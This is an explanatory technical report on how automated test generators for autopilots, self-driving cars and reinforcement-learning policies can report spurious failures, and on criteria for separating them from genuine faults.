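# Telling spurious failures from genuine faults in automated testing of autonomous systems

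## How an automated test can fail a system that is not at fault

In automated testing of autonomous systems, a program rather than a human tester creates the situations in which engineers try out a self-driving car, an aircraft controller, a robot or a software agent. This program is the *test generator*, and the car, controller, robot or agent is the *system under test*. The test generator usually works in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. A *failure* is an observed violation of a requirement, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or an aircraft missing its altitude. A *fault* is a defect in the system that can cause a failure. Engineers repair faults, but a test generator can only report failures. A *spurious failure* is a failed test that no fault in the system under test explains.

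### One turn of the search

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) tested an autopilot from a set of benchmark models that Lockheed Martin published. The autopilot has a single requirement: once engaged in calm air, it must bring the aircraft to a set altitude within 500 seconds. The inputs include the throttle and a pitch wheel that points the nose up or down, both of which the pilot controls. If the set altitude were 600 metres above the starting point, for example, a climb of 1.2 metres a second would be enough.

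The generator first picks a batch of inputs from the *search domain*, the permitted range of every input. The simulator flies each one and records the aircraft's height. A *fitness function* then turns the recording into one number that says how far the system was from passing or failing. For the autopilot, a simple one would allow a tolerance of 10 metres:

fitness = 10 m − (smallest gap between the aircraft and the set altitude during the 500 seconds)

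An aircraft that comes within 3 metres scores +7, and one that levels off 40 metres short scores −30. The *oracle* is the rule or program that decides whether a run passed or failed, and here it only checks the sign of the score. The generator then ranks the batch, keeps the tests with the worst scores, recombines their inputs, changes a few values at random and runs the new tests. It repeats this until the time budget runs out, then outputs every test that the oracle marked as failed.

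Working tools differ from this mostly in scale. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of an automated emergency brake in scenarios defined by three numbers: the car's target speed, the distance at which a pedestrian starts crossing the road, and the pedestrian's speed. Their generator evolved batches of 20 scenarios for three hours. A typical fitness function for this kind of test is the smallest distance between the *ego vehicle* (the car that the driving system under test controls) and anyone else on the road.

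Test generators search for failures instead of trying inputs blindly because failures are rare and simulation is slow. *AV-Fuzzer*, an earlier generator for driving tests, exposed on average 50 failures in 1,000 simulations, according to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, mention an industrial satellite model that needs about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight, and a thorough test takes hundreds of such runs. Many generators therefore use a *surrogate model*, a fast learned model that predicts a test's result without running the simulator. With or without a surrogate, the generator concentrates its tests where the scores are worst.

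### Why the search drifts towards impossible tests

If the nose is held down and the engine is left close to idle for the whole flight, the aircraft sinks from the first second. It is closest to the set altitude at the start, when it is 600 metres below, so the test scores −590. No other flight from that starting point can score lower, because the smallest gap can never exceed the gap at the start.

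Put a flawless autopilot in the same aircraft, under the same inputs, and the score is still −590. The test fails for a good autopilot and for a bad one alike, so its result carries no information about which of the two is on board. Jodat and colleagues checked the point against the handbook of the De Havilland Beaver, the aircraft type in question: to climb, the pilot has to set the throttle high enough and must not point the nose down. (They reached the handbook by way of a *failure model*, a set of readable rules that say which inputs lead to failure.)

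An autopilot that levels off 40 metres short when given correct inputs has a real fault, and the test that shows it scores −30. A generator that ranks tests by score will put every nose-down test ahead of this one, breed from those, and fill the next batch with variations on them. After a few rounds, the test that showed the real fault may have dropped out of the population. Many generators try to keep the population varied, which slows this drift, but the fitness function has no term for whether any pilot would hold the nose down like that.

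The same thing happens when the generator is a learning agent. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes test methods that train a second car to provoke collisions with the ego vehicle. If every collision earns the same reward, the second car can learn to cause them with absurdly aggressive manoeuvres, such as cutting in so close that the ego vehicle has no time to react. *Misbehavior Forecasting* notes that a tester could in theory make any test fail by introducing sufficiently unrealistic changes, such as excessive speeds for the surrounding traffic. A raw count of failures therefore depends partly on how unrealistic the generator's scenarios were allowed to be.

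### Four sources of spurious failure

**Inputs that break an environment assumption.** An *environment assumption* is a condition on the surroundings or inputs under which the system has to work, such as "the nose is not held down". *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) gives a less obvious example from a maritime satellite called ESAIL. When the satellite already points almost exactly where it should, its attitude controller must command practically no torque about one axis. Tested by itself, the controller broke this requirement for some inputs. The missing assumption was a ten-term formula relating the satellite's estimated speed to the momentum of its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. When inputs were restricted to those that satisfy the formula, the controller met the requirement,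 and Gaaloul and colleagues concluded that its algorithm had no fault. Such a formula is hard to guess, and they note that engineers rarely document environment assumptions in full, so a test generator may produce inputs that violate them.

Systems built on neural networks make this worse because they do not raise an error when an input is invalid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts them with a square-root function, which should raise an error when it receives a negative number. An animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return the name of an animal.

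**Scenarios that no competent system could pass.** Each input to a scenario may be ordinary even though the combination makes a collision unavoidable. A car travelling at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h) that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop, before any allowance for reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit the pedestrian whoever or whatever is driving. A collision is called *avoidable* if some feasible action of the ego vehicle would have prevented it. Limiting each input separately does not exclude unavoidable collisions, since 14 metres a second and 10 metres are both reasonable values, so some generators check the scenario as a whole. The generator described in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) ensures that every vehicle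 starts on the road and that its driving task has a solution.

**Simulator artefacts.** A *simulator artefact* is an outcome caused by an error in the simulator's physics, rendering or timing. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that makes an emergency stop because an edge of the digital map is disconnected. They sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from one traffic simulation and labelled 690 of them as artefacts, using their own judgement. When they checked a sample of 141 cases from this and other pools of events, the artefact label held up perfectly. Exact agreement across all labels was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over what counts as a duplicate.

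The same test can also give different results in different simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system in three simulators, using the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Results can even vary between runs in a single simulator, for instance when messages between it and the driving software arrive at slightly different moments. A test that passes on some runs and fails on others, although nobody deliberately changed anything, is called a *flaky test*.

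A test can fail a system that behaved correctly because its oracle, the check that decides whether the system passed, is wrong. An oracle that checks an autopilot's altitude only in the five-hundredth second will fail an aircraft that reached the required altitude after 400 seconds and then correctly obeyed an instruction to descend. Test generators for image classifiers usually alter a picture whose label is known and assume that the label still applies. Riccio and Tonella found that it does not always apply. If the changes turn a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right, but the oracle records a mistake. For driving tests, *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports a manual audit of 169 failures from *DriveFuzz*, a test generator for driving software. The auditors disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 cases and could not decide in 19 more. A disagreement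 does not necessarily mean that nothing went wrong, since the car may have run a red light as well as leaving its lane, so these figures put only a loose bound on how common wrong verdicts are.

The sources of spurious failure overlap. The nose-down flight breaks an assumption and is also unsurvivable, and a simulator error can make a correct oracle fail a test over a collision that never happened.

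### What "valid failure" means

The definition of "valid failure" varies across the literature, so readers should check it each time. For Humeniuk and colleagues, a collision is valid if the other car respected a safe distance when it started its manoeuvre. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco call a failure valid when the system fails the same test in all the simulators they compare. Riccio and Tonella write instead of valid *inputs*, which a person who knows the domain can label confidently. They distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal.

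These definitions miss different kinds of spurious failure. The nose-down flight would fail in any decent flight simulator, so it would count as valid under the agreement rule. A crash after a fair lane change may still come from a glitch in the only simulator that ran it. A picture that everyone recognises can still carry the wrong expected label. Jodat and colleagues use "spurious" only for failures from inputs that violate environment assumptions, which leaves out glitches and bad oracles.

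From here on, a failure is *genuine* if a fault in the system under test explains it and *spurious* if no such fault does, regardless of which of the four sources caused it. This report uses "valid" only alongside the cited work's definition of the term.

### Bad inputs still matter

The nose-down flight is still worth keeping, because pilots make errors and sensors break. On the Boeing 737 MAX, erroneous data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated software that trimmed the nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes. A tester who had dismissed such readings as impossible input would have missed the hazard.

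Robustness testing, as Hutchison and colleagues (2018) describe it, deliberately uses boundary, exceptional and invalid inputs and looks for failures such as aborts. It has found critical defects in software from operating systems to the libraries of the Java language. Jodat and colleagues also write that spurious failures from invalid inputs indicate a need for additional safeguards, and that a rule describing such inputs can help engineers build protection against misuse by the pilot. But they object that these tests do not exercise the system's main function, so a strategy that finds hundreds of them can inspire unjustified confidence in the strategy.

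Whether a failure is spurious depends on both the input and the requirement. The nose-down flight is a spurious failure if the requirement is "reach the set altitude within 500 seconds". If the requirement were "warn the pilot when the commanded climb is impossible", the same flight would be a fair test, and an autopilot that stayed silent would have a genuine fault. The designers are the ones to decide whether the second requirement should have been written, and a large number of spurious failures gives them reason to consider it.

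### The two ways of being wrong

Treating spurious failures as genuine wastes engineers' time on defects that do not exist and inflates the failure count. Of the 1,219 events that Cui and colleagues sorted, they attributed 230 to failures of the driving system, so counting every alarm would have overstated the number more than fivefold. Even an accurate count does not give a failure rate, which depends on the *operational distribution*, meaning how often each situation occurs in real use. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures from ordinary, critical and abnormal test cases without explaining how the mix relates to real-world frequencies.

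The opposite error is to discard a genuine failure as spurious, which leaves the fault in the system. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues encountered both errors when they combined a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one. Failures that appear only in the simplified simulator waste search effort. Failures that appear only in the detailed one go unnoticed if testers rely on the simplified one for the final verdict, and the researchers consider this the more critical problem. Filters that discard spurious failures can be dangerous even when they are very precise. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a study of the Chromium browser project, reports that methods for spotting flaky tests reached a precision of 99.2% but would have missed about three quarters of the regression faults, the defects that new code changes had introduced.

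## Criteria for calling a failure the system's own fault

Before testers can discard a failure as spurious, they need a rule for deciding when the system is to blame. They can ask whether the environment stayed within agreed conditions, whether any controller could have passed the test, whether the system passes a harder version of the test, or whether another system passes the same test. Each question requires different knowledge, and the answers can conflict for the same crash.

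### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers often write a requirement in two parts: an environment assumption A, and a guarantee G that the system must deliver whenever A holds. Working with such pairs goes by the name *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The requirement is the implication "if A, then G", and there is only one way to violate it:

violation = A holds and G fails

For the autopilot, the guarantee G is reaching the set altitude in time, and the assumption A might be that the pilot does not hold the nose down. A is false on the nose-down flight, so the autopilot cannot violate the requirement on that flight, whatever it does. The same scheme assigns fault among the parts of a system. If the altitude sensor guarantees readings within 5 metres of the truth, the autopilot may take that guarantee as an assumption, and a crash that follows a reading 200 metres off counts as the sensor's fault.

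An oracle should check the assumption A only up to the moment when G fails. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light in the tenth second of a test, and another car breaks the speed limit in the twentieth. The assumption "everyone else obeys the speed limit" is false for the run as a whole, so under a literal reading of the formula, running the red light would not count as the self-driving car's fault.

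The bigger difficulty is that engineers seldom write A down in full, as the case of the satellite ESAIL showed. For cars, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a broad assumption called nominal conditions: the vehicle has no defects, road markings and signs are clear, and all other road users comply with traffic regulations. This assumption is easy to state but very strong, because real drivers exceed the speed limit all the time. Under it, a crash with a car going 2 km/h too fast would not count as the autopilot's fault.

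An assumption can also be fitted to the system. If A is "the input is one of those on which the system passes", every failure lies outside A, and even a terrible autopilot meets its requirement whenever A holds. An assumption therefore needs some justification besides the test results, such as a pilot's handbook or the traffic code, especially when a program has learned the assumption from those results.

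*DoppelTest*, a test generator for driving software, avoids having to specify what other drivers may do. Every vehicle in its scenarios runs a copy of the system under test, so if two of them collide, the system is at fault whichever car caused it. However, this means the system is never tested with other kinds of drivers. The method also produces many duplicate accidents. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites an analysis in which 52 of 330 *DoppelTest* scenarios ended in accidents, but only 4 of the 52 were distinct.

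### False rejection and false acceptance

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* names the two errors that a test can make. One of these, a *false rejection*, occurs when a test fails the system over a situation that the system could not have handled safely under nominal conditions. In the paper's example, an ego vehicle on a priority road crosses side roads that have stop signs. The ego vehicle may assume that cars on the side roads will stop. If one of them runs the sign and causes an accident, the autopilot has not failed.

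A *false acceptance* is a pass that does not show that the system coped with anything. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. They can therefore collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. If the ego vehicle is 100 metres away and the other car is 120 metres away, the ego vehicle will pass the test even with its cameras switched off. To rule out such passes, the framework calls for tests that the ego vehicle will fail unless it changes speed.

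A good test must avoid both of these errors, and for simple junctions its limits can be calculated with school physics. For example, an ego vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second must give way at a crossing 20 metres ahead. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2. Another vehicle approaches on the priority road at the speed limit of 15 metres a second. For simplicity, we ignore the vehicles' lengths and assume the road beyond the crossing is clear.

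The ego vehicle needs 10 metres to stop and has 20, so waiting is always safe. It reaches the crossing in 1.7 seconds if it accelerates fully and in 2 seconds at constant speed. The other vehicle covers 25.6 metres in the first case and 30 metres in the second. If the other vehicle starts more than 30 metres away, the ego vehicle gets across first without having to notice it, so passing the test shows little. Between 25.6 and 30 metres, the ego vehicle can go first only by speeding up. Below 25.6 metres, it has to give way. As long as the test starts the ego vehicle at least one braking distance from the crossing, some safe action exists, so no collision can be a false rejection.

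The researchers tested eight open autopilots near these limits in four types of scenario. Each autopilot had accidents near the switch from waiting to going in at least two of the four types. They often seemed to overestimate how quickly the ego vehicle could get across. The highest failure rate was 71.5% of test cases, for the autopilot Transfuser at intersections with yield signs. These failures are hard to dismiss as spurious because the tests were constructed so that waiting would have been safe. However, the tests were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

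### Avoidability and the problem of hindsight

The junction calculation is a special case of avoidability. Under the general criterion, any failure, not only a collision, counts against the system if some feasible controller would have passed the same test. A feasible controller must drive the same vehicle, with the same brakes and tyres, on the same road. Some testers use a formula for a safe following distance instead of searching for a controller, but most traffic situations are too complicated for a formula, so they run a comparison controller in the simulator.

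The comparison controller can easily have an unfair advantage. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. A controller chosen after the crash, using a recording of it, can start braking before the child is visible. With enough notice, it can avoid any crash, if necessary by not driving at all.

Even a short notice can be unfair. Imagine a cyclist just ahead who will swerve left or right at the last moment, too late for the ego vehicle to react. If the cyclist swerves left, a car that had moved right would have been safe, and the other way round. Two statements are easy to confuse here:

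- for each thing the cyclist might do, there is a controller that avoids the crash;
- there is a controller that avoids the crash whatever the cyclist does.

Only the first statement is true of the cyclist. A comparison controller picked with hindsight establishes that statement, but fairly blaming the system requires something close to the second.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, built an automatic version of this check. They tested a *planner*, the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's movements, at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Two other cars took part, driven by policies that the researchers had trained to behave differently from one another. (A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each situation.) After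 each collision, the method goes through these steps:

1. It rewinds the simulation by two seconds, a figure that the researchers took from studies of human reaction times.
2. It restarts the planner with different settings, up to 100 times. The three settings control how the car brakes and how wide an area ahead it watches. If any combination avoids the crash, the failure is avoidable by this planner.
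3. If none does, it hands the car to a different controller, which considers 30 random actions at each moment and takes the one with the lowest estimated chance of a later crash. If this controller escapes, the failure is avoidable in general.
4. If it also crashes, the method labels the failure unavoidable.

After the rewind, the other cars keep driving by their own policies rather than replaying their recorded movements, so they can respond to what the ego vehicle now does differently.

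The researchers ran 60,000 tests and recorded 511 collisions. New settings would have avoided 241 of them and the substitute controller another 136. The remaining 134, about a quarter, were classed as unavoidable. That share depended heavily on the traffic. When the ego vehicle went straight on against cars turning right, with varied drivers, 15 of 153 collisions were unavoidable. At the crossing, where the drivers all behaved much alike, 11 of 23 were. In one group of unavoidable collisions, another car left its course and drove aggressively at the ego vehicle.

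In one avoidable collision, a leading car stopped suddenly at a corner. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it because the planner monitored too narrow an area ahead. Monitoring a wider area should have prevented this collision, though Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could affect the planner's behaviour in other situations.

The warning relates to the hindsight problem. The simulator is deterministic, so all 100 attempts face the same opening situation and the same driving policies. Settings that happen to work against those policies may be useless against others, but the search keeps them anyway. The result proves only the weaker of the two statements about the cyclist. The substitute controller is fairer because it gets one attempt and acts on the current situation, but it is given the exact position and speed of every vehicle, which a real car must estimate from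 its sensors.

The method can also call a failure unavoidable when the system was at fault. "Unavoidable" means only that no way out was found with 100 settings and one substitute controller. The two-second rewind may also be too short. It was ample in these tests, since the ego vehicle never exceeded 2 metres a second and could stop from that speed in 2 metres. But a car doing 30 metres a second on a wet road, braking at no more than 5 metres per second squared, needs 90 metres to stop. Two seconds before it hits a stationary lorry it is 60 metres away, so the method would call the crash unavoidable even if the lorry had been in plain view for half a kilometre. A longer rewind would fix this case, but it would also make the method more likely to count failures as avoidable only because of hindsight.

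Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, put avoidability into the search itself, so that the generator looks for collisions that the car only just failed to avoid. Their generator minimises this cost:

cost = (1 + s) × (v² + t²)

Here v is the relative speed at impact, s is the share of the vehicle's side that the impact covers, and t is the shortest time to collision during the run, which is zero if the vehicles touch. (For a near miss, the formula uses the speed and contact area of the collision that would have followed.) The formula gives 1.1 for a scrape at 1 metre a second over a tenth of the side, and 450 for a full-width crash at 15 metres a second. The generator ranks the scrape higher because a slightly different speed or steering angle would have prevented it. This steers the search away from the unavoidable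 crashes that an ordinary fitness function tends to favour. A low value suggests that the system could have avoided the collision but does not prove it, because a car boxed in at a red light can suffer a very gentle collision that it could not have avoided.

### Failing the easier test

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) also ask whether bad decisions caused a failure or the circumstances made it inevitable. They point out that answering this directly requires knowing the best possible solution, which usually takes too much computation to find for every test. They instead judge a policy against its own successes. If the policy solves a hard test but fails an easier version of it (a *relaxation*), it has a bug.

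*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* makes the argument exact by defining "easier": test t is no harder than test s if every safe way of driving through s is also safe in t. If a policy passes s but fails t, the failure was avoidable, because the way it drove through s would also have been safe in t. Showing this doesn't require building a comparison controller.

In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a policy pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top. They made a test easier by starting the pole closer to vertical. For example, if the policy balances a pole that starts 8 degrees from vertical but drops one that starts at 4 degrees, with everything else equal, the second test reveals a bug. They found over 100 such bugs, typically at larger or negative starting angles and positions. They counted each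 of these failing tests as a separate bug, so a few weaknesses in the policy could account for all of them.

A 4-degree start is not always easier than an 8-degree start. The exact argument does not carry over, because the pushes that save a pole at 8 degrees would throw a pole at 4 degrees over the other way. If the pole starts at rest in the middle of the track, a smaller angle is surely easier to correct. But a Cart Pole test also sets how fast the pole is rotating. A pole that leans 8 degrees to the right and is swinging back at just the right speed will come upright almost by itself. With the same swing, a pole that starts at 4 degrees will pass the vertical and fall to the left. A tester who reduced only the angle would have made this test harder and might blame the policy for the result.

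The relations are safer when the change removes an obstacle or moves it away. According to Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eniser and colleagues wrote their relations by hand for three Atari-like games, based on making obstacles easier to avoid. Eisenhut and colleagues derive such relations automatically for planning problems, in which a policy must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. One of their methods records the lowest-cost solution known from each state. If one state has a solution of cost 10, any state that is at least as easy must have a solution of cost 10 or less, so a policy that does worse there has a bug. They found bugs in neural-network policies much faster this way than with oracles that search for a better solution.

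Driving software also sometimes fails a test after passing a harder one. In the junction experiments, a test becomes easier if the approaching vehicle starts further away. All four end-to-end autopilots, which use a neural network for everything from sensor input to driving, passed some tests and then had accidents in easier ones. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the scenario types affected. Of the four autopilots built from separate modules, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also cites earlier work which found that an autopilot can pass a test but fail it when the whole arrangement is rotated on the map.

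Such results also show that, for these autopilots, testers cannot take the common shortcut of assuming that easier tests are safe once the system passes the hardest feasible one.

The relaxation criterion misses a large class of faults because it needs a success to start from. It detects only inconsistent performance, so a policy that drops the pole every time has no bugs by this definition.

### When another system passes

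Testers can also use *differential testing*, which runs two or more systems on the same input and compares the results. If one passes and another fails, the input was solvable. This method doesn't require a theory of what makes a test easy, but it does require a second system good enough to be worth comparing.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, train the second system on the first system's test records. They used five simulated tasks, including Cart Pole, Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car out of a valley) and two walking robots. An existing test generator searched for two hours for starting positions from which the trained agent failed, while the researchers recorded everything the agent did. They then trained a "challenger" agent on these recordings alone. A second two-hour search ran both agents from the same starting positions and reported a bug whenever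 the challenger earned a higher total reward.

With the best of three training methods, this produced an average of 2,518 bugs per task, from about 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Not all of these are failures, because He and colleagues counted any difference in reward as what they call an optimality bug. In Mountain Car, every step costs one point, so an agent that reaches the hilltop in 120 steps has a bug if the challenger needs 119. The 3,752 bugs in this task came from only about 58 distinct regions of starting positions. In Cart Pole, however, any agent that keeps the pole up to the end gets the maximum reward. An agent that scores less than the challenger must have dropped the pole or run off the track, so the 106 bugs there are all real failures, though in some of them the challenger may also have failed, but later.

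The search helps avoid spurious failures because its score rises with the challenger's lead over the tested agent, not with how badly the tested agent does. An impossible starting position defeats both agents, so it adds nothing to the score. Without the term for the challenger's lead, the number of bugs found in Acrobot fell from 5,450 to 2,238.

The follow-up experiment may be more useful for separating avoidable failures from the rest. He and colleagues retrained each agent on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it, then put it back in the starting positions from which it had originally failed outright. The retrained agents passed all of them in Cart Pole and Mountain Car. Failures fell by 90% in Acrobot and by 98% in Walker2D, the two-legged robot. All the failures that disappeared were avoidable, since an agent with the same body has now avoided them. In Hopper, the one-legged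 robot, about 40 of 154 failures remained, and the experiment does not show whether success from those positions is impossible or the retrained agent is still not good enough.

All this assumes that the same start always leads to the same result. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, the researchers ran each agent five times from every start and reported a bug only if a statistical test favoured the challenger. They found about 88 bugs in two hours instead of 1,739, partly because each start now took ten runs instead of two.

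Real driving software rarely has a reward that testers can compare. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum, 2025) instead compares the steering commands of five versions of OpenPilot, comma.ai's commercially available driver-assistance system, on three public collections of road images. The images come without correct answers, and most would allow many acceptable commands, so a difference between two versions is weak evidence of a failure. The framework therefore uses a statistical analysis to find differences larger than normal variation, judges how severe they are, and checks that they persist, since a vehicle will hardly react to a single odd command. Woodlief and colleagues report that severe, lasting failures remained after this filtering.

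Disagreement between versions is weaker evidence than a challenger's success. When versions disagree over a set of images, none of them has driven through the bend, so the disagreement does not establish which one is right. Versions of one product are also likely to share design decisions and training data, and a fault they share produces no disagreement.

### Where the criteria disagree

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a case whose classification would depend on which of these criteria is used. An automated vehicle drove laps of a route at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, among many background vehicles. In some encounters it had the right of way and did not yield, and it crashed several times. The testers consider the choice not to yield understandable but also describe the behaviour as rigid.

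If the requirement assumes that others respect priority, a crash caused by another vehicle failing to yield does not count against the vehicle under test. Under the avoidability criterion, it does count if braking would still have prevented it once the other vehicle was clearly not going to stop. A more cautious system would probably have passed on the same route. The relaxation criterion might not reveal a fault, because a vehicle that insists on its priority may do so in easy and hard encounters alike. Human drivers generally have to brake for someone about to run a stop sign, whoever has priority, which is a reason not to judge these crashes by the requirement's assumption alone.

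| Criterion | What testers need to know | When it blames the system wrongly | When it excuses the system wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee | The complete environment assumption | The assumption leaves out a condition | The assumption excludes situations that the system ought to handle |
| Avoidability | What the vehicle could physically do, and what it could have perceived | The comparison controller benefits from hindsight | The search misses a way out, or the rewind is too short |
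| Relaxation | Which of two tests is easier | The "easier" test is actually harder | The system fails both tests |
| Comparison | How a second, competent system does on the same input | The other system was lucky, or the difference does not matter | Both systems have the same weakness |

Avoidability, relaxation and comparison all rely on finding a success, which shows that the test was passable. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the test was impossible, because the search may have been too short or the second system too weak. A filter that discards every failure without a matching success will therefore discard real faults, so it is safer to label such failures undecided.

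Testers cannot identify a simulator artefact with any of the four criteria either. If a glitch causes a crash and does not recur when a different controller takes over, the new controller passes and the crash looks avoidable. Nishiyama and colleagues ruled this out by making their simulator deterministic. In a non-deterministic simulator, testers should first rerun the original system unchanged to see whether it fails again.

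## Learning rules for spurious failures with surrogate models

Testers can apply the assume-guarantee criterion only if they know the environment assumptions. One way to recover missing ones is to run many tests, find regions of the search domain where every test fails, and ask someone who knows the system whether it was ever supposed to work there. Jodat and colleagues automated everything except the last step. Their method produces a failure model, made up of rules such as this one for the autopilot:

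IF pitch wheel ≤ −28 and throttle ≤ 0.1 throughout the first 300 seconds, THEN FAIL

The rule covers the nose-down flight and its many variations. An engineer can compare it directly with the pilot's handbook, whereas a list of several hundred failed flights shows little about which inputs mattered.

A program needs many tests with known results to learn where such a region begins and ends, and running them takes a long time. One autopilot run takes about half a minute, so ten hours is enough for about 1,200. A run of the other slow system in the study, which manages network traffic, takes about four and a half minutes, so ten hours is enough for only about 133. The method therefore runs some of the tests and uses surrogate models to predict the results of the rest.

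### The initial sample

A short list of values at evenly spaced times represents each input that varies over time, such as the throttle. The generator joins these values into a curve. As before, a negative fitness means that a test failed.

Suppose the initial sample is limited to 200 tests. The generator runs 100 random tests, of which 80 pass and 20 fail. Models trained on such a lopsided sample tend to perform poorly, so the next step adds 60 tests near the failures. It uses a standard technique called SMOTE, which takes a failing test, picks one of its nearest failing neighbours and places a new test on the line between them. If flights with throttle values of 0.04 and 0.10 both fail, a new flight might have a throttle of 0.07.

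SMOTE would normally label the new test a failure without running it. Jodat and colleagues discard that label and run the test, because their surrogates have to learn fitness values as well as verdicts. Running the test also shows whether it passes despite lying between two failures. Another 40 random tests complete the sample. In the experiments, this preparation took half the time budget.

### Running only the doubtful tests

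The rest of the budget goes into a loop:

1. Train a surrogate on 80% of the tests that the simulator has run. Compare its predictions with the true fitness of the other 20%, and call the average size of the error e.
2. Pick a new test at random and predict its fitness.
3. Form a band from e below the prediction to e above it.
4. If the whole band lies on one side of zero, add the test to the data set with its predicted fitness, and return to step 2.
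5. If the band crosses zero, run the system, add the test with its true fitness, and return to step 1 to retrain the surrogate.

In Jodat and colleagues' example, e is 2. A predicted fitness of 8 gives a band from 6 to 10, so the loop labels the test a pass without running it. A prediction of −1 gives a band from −3 to 1, which includes both passing and failing values, so the simulator has to run the test. If retraining later reduces e to 0.5, the same prediction gives a band from −1.5 to −0.5, and the loop can label the test a failure without running it.

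Predicted values go into the data set used to learn the rules but not into the surrogate's training data, so that the surrogate is not trained on its own predictions.

No type of surrogate is the most accurate for every system, so Jodat and colleagues train seven each time they retrain: two kinds of Gaussian process, gradient boosting, a small neural network, a regression tree, a random forest and support vector regression. The loop uses whichever has the smallest e until the next retraining.

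To measure how often the predicted labels were wrong, the researchers used 12 requirements of systems that run in under a second, so that they could run every test. On average, 1.43% of the tests in a data set had the wrong label. The best single surrogate, support vector regression, had 1.99% wrong and produced much smaller data sets. For one requirement, it produced 1,045 tests with 6 wrong labels, while the method that switches between surrogates produced 3,433 tests with 10 wrong labels.

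The 1.43% error rate covers all tests, including those run in the simulator, whose labels cannot be wrong, so the rate among predicted labels must be higher. The paper also describes its labels as always accurate, which can be true only for the tests that were run.

### Sampling near the boundary instead

Once the nose-down region is known, a test at its edge helps to locate where the rule should stop applying, whereas a test deep inside it adds little information. Jodat and colleagues therefore compared their method with two alternatives that concentrate on the boundary between passing and failing and run every test they generate.

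One alternative trains a regression tree, which splits the tests into groups by thresholds on the inputs. It finds the two groups whose average fitness is closest to zero, one above and one below, and draws new tests from within 5% of the thresholds that define them. If an input ranges from 0 to 20 and the threshold is 10, new tests have values between 9.5 and 10.5. The other uses logistic regression, which estimates a test's probability of passing. It draws a few random tests and runs the one closest to the line where that probability equals the share of passes so far.

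Boundary sampling produces no wrong labels, but it produces far fewer tests within the same budget. The regression-tree version also never widens an input's range after narrowing it, so if the first trees miss a failing region elsewhere in the search domain, later tests are unlikely to land there.

### From test results to rules

However the data set was generated, the last step converts each fitness value to "pass" or "fail" and gives the data to a rule learner called RIPPER. RIPPER builds one rule at a time, adding conditions so that the rule covers failing tests but not passing ones, and then prunes conditions that contribute little. Jodat and colleagues prefer such rules to decision trees because the rules are shorter and less repetitive.

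People influence the result at this stage by choosing which quantities may appear in a rule. For the autopilot, the researchers left out the target altitude, since the autopilot should reach any target in its range. For the network system, they added sums of inputs. This system is a *traffic shaper*, router software that divides bandwidth among eight priority classes so that video calls do not stutter when the network is busy. Traffic in different classes adds up, so a rule about a total may describe an overload better than a rule about any one class. The researchers tried all 247 possible sums of two or more classes, as well as the eight separate inputs, and kept the two options with an accuracy above 80%.

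### How accurate the failure models were

The main experiment covered 16 requirements: the 12 fast ones, three for the autopilot and one for the traffic shaper. The methods had comparable budgets, and each ran 20 times per requirement, or ten times for the slow traffic shaper. The researchers then checked the failure models on new random tests. The models built with surrogates classified 83% of these tests correctly on average. *Precision* is the share of predicted failures that are real, and *recall* is the share of real failures that the model predicts.

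| Source of the data set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary sampling, regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary sampling, logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random tests, all run | 57% | 83% |

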